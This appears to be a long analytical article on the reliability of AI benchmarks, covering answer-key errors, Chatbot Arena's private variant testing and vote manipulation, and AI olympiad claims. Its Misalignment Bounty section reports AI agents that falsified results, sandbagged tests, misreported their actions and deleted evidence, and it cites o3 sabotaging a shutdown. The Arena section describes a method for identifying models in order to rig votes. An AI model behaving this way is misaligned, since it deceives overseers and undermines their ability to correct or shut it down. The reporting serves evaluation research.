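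The organisers have announced HLE-Rolling, which they will keep correcting and extending. A stricter entry rule might prevent more errors. ARC-AGI-2 required at least two people to solve each evaluation puzzle, which also confirmed its answer keys independently of the author. Suppose, in the example above, that a question is accepted only if an independent expert also reaches the keyed answer, and that this happens for 70% of the sound questions and 5% of the faulty ones. The share of wrong keys then falls from 21% to about 2%. However, the experts must be paid, and 30% of the sound questions, probably the hardest ones, are lost. ARC's organisers could recruit members of the public, but few people have the expertise to check a specialised question such as one about hummingbird tendons.

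### A bounty for misbehaving agents

In 2025, the AI safety group Palisade Research ran the Misalignment Bounty, a contest for reproducible cases of AI agents pursuing goals that their users had not intended. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the contest received 295 entries in five weeks and awarded nine prizes. The winner got $1,000, three entries got $500 and five got $250.

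An entry consisted of a prompt, a description of the behaviour and a Docker container (a packaged computing environment that runs the same way on different machines). The advance notice, *Expression of Interest, AI Misalignment Bounty*, promised that Palisade would reproduce the behaviour before paying. Palisade ran each prompt on an agent based on OpenAI's o3, and a language model searched the records for genuine misalignment. People then examined the cases and chose the winners.

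They used eight criteria. The case had to interest the public, be explainable in two or three sentences, pose a threat that non-experts could understand, and be new. It had to be possible with current or near-future AI and stay within practical and legal limits. The outcome had to be actually harmful or unethical, and the behaviour had to arise without a contrived prompt.

Only 3% of the entries won. Turtayev and colleagues do not break down the reasons for rejection, but the criteria alone make a low rate likely. An entry with an independent 65% chance of meeting each criterion would meet all eight only 3% of the time. Some criteria also conflict, because the surest way to get dramatic behaviour from an agent is to write a dramatic prompt, which makes the behaviour less spontaneous. Even the winners did not fully satisfy every criterion. Turtayev and colleagues mark suggestive phrases in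 the winning prompts, and two of the nine prizes went to versions of the same scenario, so the judges seem to have picked the best entries rather than applied a pass mark.

Most of the winning cases were forms of reward hacking. Agents falsified results to satisfy a faulty checker, looked up or forged an answer they were supposed to work out, or deliberately did badly on a test where a high score would have counted against them. Some then misreported what they had done. In the first-prize case, an agent broke a rule about how to solve a puzzle and then tried to delete the evidence.

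As with HLE, a faulty task can look like a failure of the AI system. In one winning entry, the agent had to produce a report with a tool that contained a real bug, and a checker rejected the result. The agent reasonably fixed the bug, but it also loosened the definition it was supposed to apply and did not mention this when asked. A judge who looked only at whether the agent had altered its tools would have confused the legitimate fix with the misconduct.

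### Whether a provoked failure shows how common it is

A winning entry is enough to refute a claim that a system never behaves in a certain way, but it is little evidence of how often the system does. Entrants could revise a prompt until the agent misbehaved, and they submitted only the version that worked. If an agent misbehaves on 1% of such prompts, someone who tries 100 has a 63% chance of finding at least one case. Turtayev and colleagues distinguish this kind of search from finding unprompted misbehaviour in real-world use. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns that results from staged conditions like these are easy to misread.

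Requiring the behaviour to be reproducible rules out one-off accidents, but it shows only that a particular prompt can produce the behaviour. Turtayev and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow it. That suggests an underlying rate of roughly 3% to 14% for that one set-up. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, researchers would have to draw tasks from ordinary use before seeing any results, run each one many times and report every outcome.

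A bounty can pay for evidence that a failure is general. In GRT2, a contest in which security researchers looked for flaws in a language model, AI Village paid $50 for a single valid prompt that made the model violate its published description. Entrants could earn more by showing that the failure belonged to a clearly defined category, for example by using more varied prompts. Palisade did not vary the winning prompts itself, but it published the entries so that others could. Running the same tasks without the suggestive phrases would show how much of the behaviour those phrases had caused.

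## Chatbot Arena and the selection of favourable results

Entrants to the Misalignment Bounty could try many prompts and submit only the one that worked. AI companies have done much the same on Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by public vote. A company could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best version's score. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the Arena in 2023, and it has since become a company, first called LMArena and now Arena.

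### From votes to ratings

A visitor types any prompt, and two unnamed models answer it. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and then sees which models wrote them. Votes cast after the names appear do not count, according to the Arena's help page. The Arena has no answer key that could be stolen or contain errors, and developers can't memorise questions that visitors haven't asked yet.

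The Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each model has one number, R, and the chance that voters prefer model A to model B depends only on the gap between their numbers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The Arena's software calculates the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. A tie counts as half a win for each side (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*). Only gaps between ratings matter, so the organisers fixed an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 and rated the others relative to it.

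A gap of 100 points means that voters prefer the higher model 64% of the time, leaving ties aside. Gaps at the top are much smaller. On 30 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was tenth with 1,501, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology site IT之家. For a gap of 26 points, the formula gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.065)), or about 54%, so the tenth model would be expected to win about 46 of 100 comparisons with the first.

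The formula also gives a rough estimate of the error in a rating. Between evenly matched models, one rating point changes the win rate by about 0.144 percentage points. A win rate measured over n votes has a standard error of 50/√n percentage points, so the rating has a standard error of about 347/√n points. Gemini 4 Carbon had 4,255 votes, which gives a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% interval of about ±10 points, which matches the published ±10.

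One number per model can't represent a circle of wins like the one among Lenat's simulated fleets. But it lets the software estimate the gap between two models that have never played each other, if both have played enough common opponents.

### Twenty-seven unnamed models

Most of the criticism of the Arena goes back to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an April 2025 paper in which Singh, Nan and colleagues studied about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. They began the study after submitting Cohere's Aya Expanse in October 2024 and noticing that the Arena showed it to visitors less often than it showed commercial rivals. When they asked the organisers why, they learned that some developers were testing several variants of a model in private.

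To count these variants, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 Arena battles between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They attributed 10 variants to Google and 27 to Meta, all from March, just before Meta released its Llama 4 models. Meta had 16 more on the Arena's image leaderboard. The small company Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none.

Models sometimes name the wrong maker, so a model's account of its own origin is weak evidence, and Singh and colleagues warn that some attributions may be mistaken. But the Arena confirmed that it had helped Meta test Llama 4 before release, and its list of alleged errors in the paper did not include the number of variants. The version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* listed for the NeurIPS conference later that year says only that "one provider" tested 27 variants.

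Singh and colleagues then tried the practice themselves. They submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B under different names, without telling the organisers. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two variants of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The Arena objected that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped. They did, and the 17-point gap is only a little more than one standard error of the difference. But a developer who can publish the higher-scoring of two identical copies still gains from the noise, by about 6 points on average at that level of error. The 38-point gap between the larger variants is about 2.2 standard errors, so part of it probably reflected a real difference between them.

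### The best of ten

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants, and each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points, which corresponds to about 1,200 votes. Any one variant has a 93.3% chance of scoring less than 15 points above its true rating, and the chance that all ten do is 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%. So in about half of such tests, the highest measured rating is at least 15 points too high.

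The average excess is close to that as well. For N equally good variants with standard error s, it is

E = c × s

where c is the average of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Variants tested | c | Average excess if s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points |

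The first few variants add the most. Going from 10 to 50 variants adds only another 7 points, so a limit on private tests has to be very low to make much difference.

This is selective reporting. The developer can gain from it without learning anything from the scores, unlike an entrant who probes Kaggle's hidden answers, because the variants' scores differ partly by chance, depending on which visitors happened to vote on each one.

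Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. These gains would require spreads between variants of about 65 and 27 points respectively, so they can't both describe the same simulation.

### The Arena's answer

In its published reply, the Arena said that the paper's simulation used an arbitrary spread. The Arena's own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it said that even this gain disappears as new votes arrive. It added that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

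The 11 points are plausible. By the rule of thumb above, 3,000 votes give a standard error of 6.3 points, so the best of 50 equally strong variants would score about 14 points too high. Ties make votes less variable, which could explain why the figure is 11 rather than 14. The inflation is larger with fewer votes. At the time, the Arena listed a privately tested model once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. With 2,000 votes each, the best of 27 equally strong variants would score about 16 points too high on average.

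The Arena called such gains minimal. An 11-point gain does reflect only a small difference in quality, raising the win rate against a previously equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%. But on the leaderboard of 30 November 2026, another 11 points would have moved Claude Opus 4.7 from tenth place to a tie for third.

New votes reduce the effect of luck only gradually. If a model's first 2,000 votes put it 16 points too high and the Arena keeps them in the calculation, the excess is still 8 points after 2,000 new votes and 1.6 points after 18,000. By then, the company has usually announced the model's rank and the press has reported it.

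The argument about finding a better model is also partly right. Suppose the ten variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the measurement error is also 10. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or 14.1 points, so the winner's measured rating is on average 1.54 × 14.1, or 22 points, above the family's average. Half of that lead is luck and half is a real advantage. If the true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points instead, the winner's measured rating is on average 34 points above the family's average, and 80% of that lead is real.

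Selection mostly helps someone choosing a model to use, provided the developer releases the winner and the user wants what Arena voters want. It does more harm to comparisons between companies, because a developer whose models are slightly worse on average can outrank one that submitted a single model, as Singh and colleagues' second simulation showed. The higher rank then partly reflects how many attempts each company made.

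The Arena also denied favouring anyone. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as it had for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues had counted only four from Cohere, all part of their own experiments, but the Arena's figure included image models.

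Both sides were partly right about whether the policy was secret. In March 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group then running the Arena, published rules that let developers test an unreleased model anonymously, see the result privately and withdraw the model. But a small laboratory reading those rules might not have known that it could test several variants at once. In its reply, the Arena promised to "explicitly state" this in future, and LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* now includes the statement.

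### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the Arena in early April 2025. People who downloaded it were puzzled because it seemed no better than models ranked below it. The likely explanation, given in the press article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, is that the ranked model was a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", that was not available to the public.

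Within days, the Arena issued a statement saying that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the statement on his blog (Willison (2025)). Meta had labelled the model "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". The organisers released more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that people could judge the answers, added the downloadable version to the Arena and changed their rules.

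Luck and private testing may have helped Maverick, but the more basic problem was that its score came from a different version, which was unavailable to users. More votes would only have made that version's score more precise. Anyone who chose Maverick for its rank was therefore misled. Whether Meta broke a written rule is unclear, because it had labelled the entry as experimental, and the Arena described the episode as a difference in how it and Meta read the Arena's policy.

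### Who gets the votes and the questions

Singh and colleagues had three further complaints, about how often visitors see each model, which models the Arena retires, and who receives the data.

The most-shown models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka. The Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It also says that its calculation corrects for unequal exposure, so appearing more often doesn't bias a model's rating upwards. Even with this correction, a model with fewer votes has a wider confidence interval.

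Models that are shown more often also receive more of the visitors' questions. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google's models received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable parameters together received 29.7%. A further 41 fully open-source models, whose developers release more than the parameters, received 8.9%. The Arena called the paper's figure for open models a serious undercount and put their share at 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about definitions, because the paper's two open groups add up to 38.6%.

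A company that runs its own model for the Arena sees every prompt sent to it, while developers whose models run on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data. Seeing more prompts could help a company prepare, because some prompts recur. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

To measure how much the data helped, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of Arena data in their training mix. They tested the models on MMLU and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the Arena. For each Arena-Hard prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose between the model's answer and one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

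| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, which would be a gain of about 200 points on the Arena's scale, while general knowledge did not improve. The Arena objected that no human had voted in this experiment. Singh and colleagues had pointed to a 98.6% correlation between rankings on the two tests, but that figure came from models that had not been trained on Arena data. Goodhart's law is a reason to doubt that the correlation still holds for models that have. Some of the gain may also have come from style, because AI judges tend to favour longer and better-formatted answers, according to research cited in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data helps with Arena-like questions, but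 not that it adds 200 points on the Arena itself.

The complaint about retired models concerns how the ratings are calculated as well as fairness. The organisers' code listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that visitors almost never saw 205 of the 243 models any more. These included 80% of the proprietary models and 88–89% of the open ones.

A retired model's results stay fixed while the questions change. Prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that is strong in Russian but weak in English will keep a low rating if the Arena retires it while most questions are in English, and the models that beat it will still benefit from those wins. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, Singh and colleagues found that retiring one model halfway through rearranged the whole ranking. In another,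 with seven models, too few pairings between groups of models also produced a wrong ranking. The simulations show that retirement and sparse pairings can distort the ratings, but not how far they had distorted the real leaderboard.

### Votes from an attacker

A company could also try to raise its rating by voting for its own model. Voters aren't supposed to know which model wrote which answer, but *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes how an attacker could find out. The researchers, from Google and several universities, worked with the Arena's developers and ran the attack only in simulation.

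Asking "Who are you?" identified the model's family more than 90% of the time. The Arena discards votes on conversations in which a model gives its name, so the team also tried a less obvious method. For a set of prepared prompts, they collected 50 answers from each of 22 models and trained a simple classifier on how often each word appeared. With well-chosen prompts, the classifier recognised most of the models with more than 95% accuracy. Mathematics prompts and prompts in languages other than English worked best. Using only the length of the answer identified the model about two-thirds of the time.

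After that, the attacker sends a prepared prompt, votes for the target if it appears and abstains if it doesn't. In a simulation based on real voting records, it took 696 votes to lift the second-placed model to first and 3,127 to lift the fifth-placed model to first. Most battles don't include the target, so the attacker needed roughly 65 prompts per vote, or about 45,000 prompts in the first case and 206,000 in the second. Huang and colleagues cite separate work by Min and others in which a few hundred added votes changed the top ranks.

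The attacker's main burden is sending those 65 prompts per vote, so limiting how much one visitor can do is a useful defence. The Arena already had such limits, along with bot protection and a system for detecting malicious users. After the team reported the weakness in August 2024, the Arena began to add reCAPTCHA tests and logins. It said it knew of no real attempt to manipulate the leaderboard.

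Unequal sampling weakens this defence. When a model takes part in 34% of the day's battles, an attacker meets it about once in every three prompts instead of once in 65. The model's own developer could also train it to answer certain prompts in a recognisable way. Singh and colleagues note that the Arena tells developers when a test begins and what their model's codename is.

### How few votes decide first place

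Huang and colleagues asked how many honest votes would have to be missing for the top rank to change. There are too many combinations to try them all, so their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, deletes the most influential votes, and recalculates the ratings exactly. On Chatbot Arena, removing 0.003% of the votes, or one or two in a set of 50,000, was enough to put another model first.

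The researchers confirmed every change they report by recalculating the rankings, although their method can miss others. The result is less alarming than it sounds, because they removed the votes that mattered most, and deleting one or two at random would almost never have the same effect. The finding mainly shows that the two leaders were practically tied, which a careful reader could also have seen from the confidence intervals. Rankings from MT-bench, a smaller test with expert judges and carefully written questions, were harder to overturn.

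The top of the leaderboard in late 2026 was just as close. Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by 7 points, or about 1.2 standard errors. Carbon had entered in first place two weeks earlier with 4,273 votes, according to IT之家's table of 16 November, but by the end of the month its total had fallen to 4,255. Over the same fortnight, Argon's total grew from 20,779 to 28,856. The tables don't show why Carbon gained no votes, but without new votes to offset it, any early luck would remain in its rating.

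### What voters reward

The Arena measures the preferences of its visitors, who are not representative of everyone who uses language models. Singh and colleagues write that the visitors lean towards software developers. In one published sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. The Arena also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded many long documents.

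Visitors vote quickly, and they often can't check an answer. If someone asks about a medical symptom, a confident reply with headings and a friendly tone may beat a shorter, more accurate one. Agreeing with the visitor probably helps too, particularly when the question contains an opinion. *Why machines will still not rule the world* concludes that such leaderboards measure persuasiveness on typical questions rather than performance in long, consequential tasks. That seems too sweeping, because a visitor who asks for a working web page can see whether it works, but the criticism is stronger for questions of fact.

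The Arena's researchers responded to part of this in 2024 with ratings adjusted for style. They added differences in answer length and in the use of headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry calculation, which then estimates how much each feature affects votes. If model A leads model B by 30 points, and its answers are longer by an amount that usually adds 20 points, its adjusted lead is 10 points.

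The adjustment makes padding less effective, but it only covers features that software can count, and there is no obvious way to count flattery. The adjustment can also take deserved credit away from some answers that are longer because they contain more of what the visitor asked for.

In October 2026 the Arena added a ranking for faults that a quick vote may miss. The ranking covers unauthorised actions, false attributions and false claims to have finished a task, according to Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones*. OpenAI's models led the preliminary table.

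### Who pays for the Arena

The Arena, which began as a university project, raised $100 million in May 2025 from investors led by Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office, at a reported valuation of $600 million (PYMNTS, *Chatbot Arena Raises $100 Million for Platform That Compares AI Models*, 2025). It raised another $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion. In October, Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led a $200 million investment at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*.

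The site is free to use. The company earns its revenue from detailed evaluations, which it has sold to AI laboratories and other businesses since September 2025. LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with. Annualised revenue rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million in June 2026.

The company describes itself as the neutral third party that the industry needs, but it gets some of its income from companies whose models it ranks. There is no evidence that payments have affected the ratings, and anyone can inspect the code that calculates them. It is harder to check the organisers' other decisions, such as how often to show a model or when to retire it. Customers also have a commercial interest in keeping their private tests confidential.

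### The rules in late 2026

Arena's policy in force in late October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, addresses only some of Singh and colleagues' five recommendations.

| Recommendation of April 2025 | Policy in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, with no withdrawals | Developers see the scores of unreleased models privately and may withdraw the models |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Several variants allowed, subject to capacity, with no stated limit |
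| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Show models according to how uncertain their ratings are | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments for integrity and user experience |
| List every retired model | Public list of all models retired from battles |

The Maverick problem has the clearest remedy. A company that wants a score before general release must now publicly promise to release the model within two weeks and confirm in writing that the released model will be identical to the one tested. If the released model differs, the Arena removes it until the Arena can test the public version. Once the Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test, and the Arena publishes the score.

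Arena's rules on showing models have become vaguer in one respect. In April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still gave showing new and leading models more often as an example of an adjustment Arena could make. The later text drops the example, but Arena keeps the right to adjust. Companies that test unreleased models still receive conversation data to help improve them, so the complaint about unequal access to data still applies.

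The central complaint, about selection, also remains valid in a milder form. The Arena marks the rating of a privately tested model as preliminary until "enough fresh votes" arrive after release. In its 2025 reply, it promised a threshold of 2,000 votes for any model chosen from more than ten tested in parallel, but the current policy gives no number. Singh and colleagues repeated their finding on private testing, along with their other findings, in slides for NeurIPS 2025.

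They had also asked developers to disclose how many variants they tested before each launch. Disclosure would take the Arena almost no work and would not require anyone to publish a poor score. A reader who knew that a model was the best of ten variants, each scored with a standard error of 10 points, could assume that luck had raised its score by up to about 15 points on average and ignore any smaller lead.

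## AI systems at mathematics and programming olympiads

OpenAI gave an unreleased model the problems from the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), arranged its own marking and announced a gold-medal-level score. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later, with confirmation from the IMO's president. Neither company had entered the contest, because the IMO's regulations invite only countries, each of which may send up to six contestants.

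### Fresh problems and the rules around them

Olympiad organisers write hard new problems every year and keep them secret until the exam, so a model trained beforehand can't have memorised the answers. El País's *Cómo los gigantes de la IA intentaron tomar al asalto*, a critical reconstruction from 2026, describes the selection of problems for the 2025 exam. Participating countries proposed 250 problems, and the markers kept about 30. Around two dozen people then met for 10 to 12 hours a day to choose the final six.

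A secret problem can still resemble an old one. In the comments on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, a reader found Google's proof of the first problem so neat and unusual that he wondered whether the training data had included an equivalent problem.

AI systems' scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad can be compared with those of the students who compete. About 600 students sit two papers of four and a half hours each. Every problem is worth 7 points, for a maximum of 42, and roughly the top 8% of students receive gold medals. But a student's score also reflects the exam conditions, and an AI company can nominally meet some of these without putting its system under the same constraints in practice.

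On the problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 points, which the company called silver-medal standard. People first had to translate the problems into formal mathematical language, and according to Willison, the systems spent up to three days on some of them. A company can now keep to the contestants' limit of four and a half hours per session and still run many processors in parallel.

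A student works alone and hands in one set of proofs, whereas many AI systems write several solutions and select the best. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* compares the AI systems' method to a group of students who work separately, then meet and submit only the best answer.

Making several attempts at each problem can raise a model's score substantially. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of proving any given problem in one attempt. Its chance of proving five out of five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If it makes eight independent attempts at each problem and always recognises a correct proof, its chance rises to (1 − 0.7⁸)⁵, or about 74%. This isn't dishonest, because recognising a correct proof is itself a mathematical skill. But the score then depends on the computing budget as well as the model, as Chollet found with ARC.

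Marking is also hard to reproduce. *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025) describes how it works. vEnhance is the pen name of Evan Chen, a coach of the US team who has also served as a coordinator, the IMO's term for a marker. The coordinators for each problem solve it themselves and write a detailed marking scheme before they see any student's work. They then meet each national team's leader, who argues for the students' points, and try to keep the marks consistent across countries.

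### July 2025

The students sat the papers on 15 and 16 July on Australia's Sunshine Coast. According to El País, the IMO had invited representatives of Google, OpenAI, Harmonic, Huawei, Numina and ByteDance. On 17 July the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, emailed the coordinators to ask for volunteers to mark the companies' solutions. He later said that marking six companies' solutions had seemed no more work than marking those of six extra students.

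The unpaid coordinators, who were short of sleep, refused. They asked the companies to hold back results for at least a week after the closing ceremony so that the students would get the attention. They thought that companies that stood to profit from the marking should help fund the IMO. They also wanted to know what information and algorithms the models used, and doubted that a marking scheme written for people would suit a machine.

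Dolinar passed on the request for a delay and says that the companies accepted it. El País adds that OpenAI never replied.

OpenAI announced on Saturday 19 July that its model had scored 35 out of 42, with full marks on five problems and none on the sixth. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher, said the model had followed the students' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. Three former IMO medallists had marked each proof independently and then agreed on a score.

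Accounts conflict on exactly when OpenAI announced its IMO result. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* says the announcement came before the closing ceremony, while *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post by one of the graders, says it came within an hour of the students receiving their medals. OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company's only contact with the IMO was to tell one organiser about the post. According to Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* (2025), that organiser asked OpenAI to wait until the ceremony was over, and it did.

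Even if Brown's statement is accurate, the students' supporters could still have a grievance, because the companies working with the IMO had received a stricter request. According to The Express Tribune, their agreed announcement date was 28 July. After OpenAI's post, Google moved its announcement up to 21 July, while Harmonic kept to the original date. The grader complains in *IMO 2025* that press coverage of the olympiad then turned to the AI models.

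### How official the marking was

Google's model had solved the same five problems, also for 35 points. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, wrote that IMO coordinators had "officially graded and certified" the results by the criteria they used for students. Dolinar confirmed the score in the same announcement and called the solutions clear and precise.

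Some IMO graders disputed claims that AI solutions had been "officially" graded. In *IMO 2025*, a grader recalls that employees of an AI company (not OpenAI) approached graders with laptops during the closing dinner and asked them to mark solutions on the spot. He calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because consulting one or two coordinators is very different from going through the olympiad's full procedure. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* makes the same point. Real marks depend on a confidential scheme and on discussion with other coordinators and team leaders, and no formal agreement governed the AI entries.

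These accounts are compatible if a few coordinators checked Google's proofs individually after the group had refused. Google's score would then have had better support than OpenAI's, which no IMO coordinator had marked, but less than a student's. A note at the end of Google's announcement says the IMO checked only the submitted answers, not the system or process behind them. Dolinar said the IMO could not validate how much computing the models used, whether people were involved, or whether anyone could reproduce the results.

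Strict marking mattered more than usual because the threshold for gold was exactly 35, so losing one point on any of the five proofs would have meant silver. Chen, who marked the third problem, recalls that the marking scheme was harsh that year and that in several meetings he had to call over the problem captain to tell a team leader that it really was that strict.

Both companies published their proofs, however, so anyone can check them. A commenter on the coordinator's post went through both companies' answers to the first, fourth and fifth problems and expected them to earn full marks, although OpenAI's were clumsily written. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) found no logical gap in any of the five.

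The companies did not publish their prompts at the time, which also leaves doubt about whether the prompts included hints for particular problems. Other researchers got an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the same five problems after telling it, for example, to use induction on the first. Google said that it had given its model general tips on IMO problems and a collection of good solutions to other problems. Such general advice resembles a student's training, while a hint about a particular problem would have supplied part of the solution.

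El País calls the story that AI had won a medal a lie. AI won no medal, so headlines saying it had were false. OpenAI claimed "gold medal-level performance", which readers could easily mistake for a claim to have won a medal. The phrase describes the quality of the proofs, which are correct.

The lack of an agreed procedure also allowed selective reporting. The IMO publishes every student's marks, but a company with a bad result could have kept it private.

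### Five accessible problems and one brutal one

The 2025 exam was a poor test of how far the models had advanced. Chen rates olympiad problems by difficulty and describes a rating of 50 as "brutal". He rated the five problems that the models solved 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and the sixth 50. According to Epoch AI, only one other IMO since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower. Students also found the five problems accessible, and 45 students tied on 35 points.

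Google's 2024 system had already solved a problem rated 40, and in May 2025 Gemini solved one rated 30 from the US national olympiad. Epoch AI concludes that the new results showed little additional ability. It credits the models with reliability, because each had one submission per problem and made no errors in five long proofs, without a program that could check them.

In the sixth problem, the solver must use as few rectangular tiles as possible to cover a grid of 2,025 by 2,025 squares, leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and every column. The best arrangement uses far fewer tiles than the natural first guess of 4,048. A full solution must give the minimum number and prove that no arrangement uses fewer, and no language model found the right number.

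The problems that are hardest for people also differ from those that are hardest for models. The first problem was the easiest for the students, who could see that one of the lines in a triangular figure must run along its edge, and then remove that line to get a smaller triangle. Google's and OpenAI's models used paragraphs of algebra instead of this observation, and no publicly available model solved the problem. The third problem was harder for people but was the only one that public models solved consistently.

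Medals are an inconsistent measure of AI ability, as Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* warned before the exam. The threshold for gold depends only on how the students score. If one year's problems are hard for students but easy for AI, a weaker system could win gold with a score that would have earned a stronger one silver the year before.

Luck also matters because there are only six problems. If a system had an independent 80% chance of solving each one, it would solve all six 26% of the time and four or fewer 34% of the time. The same system could therefore match AlphaProof's result or get a perfect score.

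### Perfect scores in Shanghai

In July 2026, two Chinese companies announced the first perfect scores by AI systems at the maths Olympiad. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026, South China Morning Post) reports that dots-note-3.0, a model from the social media company Xiaohongshu (known abroad as RedNote), scored 42 out of 42. Huawei claimed the same score for its system Celia. Only seven of the 666 students got full marks, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

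Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that IMO organisers marked both systems' proofs. The companies received the problems after the students had finished, had to submit by a fixed deadline, and could not help their systems. This would be a real improvement on the laptops of 2025, but the account is less well supported than Google's 2025 score, which Dolinar confirmed by name. The South China Morning Post presents Xiaohongshu's result as fact without quoting anyone from the IMO, and The Standard quotes Xiaohongshu on the "official judging process".

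Four other perfect scores were not officially marked. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, reported that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI also scored 42. According to Jurnalul, Das organised the test himself, and AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude marked the proofs. Much of the press treated all six results as equal, even though a Claude-based grader had marked Anthropic's own model. These four scores may be right, but a person would need to check the proofs to confirm them.

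Xiaohongshu has said it will let anyone download dots-note-3.0. Outsiders could then give the model the exam repeatedly and count how often it gets full marks, which a single sitting can't show. They would also need evidence that the company had finished training the released version before the problems became public.

### Programming contests

Programming contests avoid most disputes about marking because a program runs and scores each submission. In 2025, OpenAI entered systems in three of the best-known contests, all of which The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) covers.

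At the International Olympiad in Informatics, the school-level programming contest, OpenAI's system ranked sixth against 330 students and reached gold level. The year before, OpenAI's system placed near the middle of the field and narrowly missed bronze.

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university teams. At its 2025 World Finals, OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems, which would have earned a team first place, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached gold level. OpenAI used several general reasoning models together. GPT-5 solved eleven problems, and an experimental model solved the last, which no human team managed, on its ninth submission. Human teams may also resubmit, so the nine attempts were within the spirit of the contest. But entrants learn from a rejection that their answer is wrong while they can still fix it, and students at the IMO get no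 such feedback.

The AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan bring together about a dozen of the world's best programmers in each of two divisions. The heuristic division sets a task with no known best answer, and entrants compete for the highest score. The algorithm division asks for exact, efficient solutions to mathematical problems. In the 2025 heuristic final, an OpenAI model worked without help for ten hours and led for much of the contest, but the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, won. OpenAI's models were not yet good enough for the algorithm division, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

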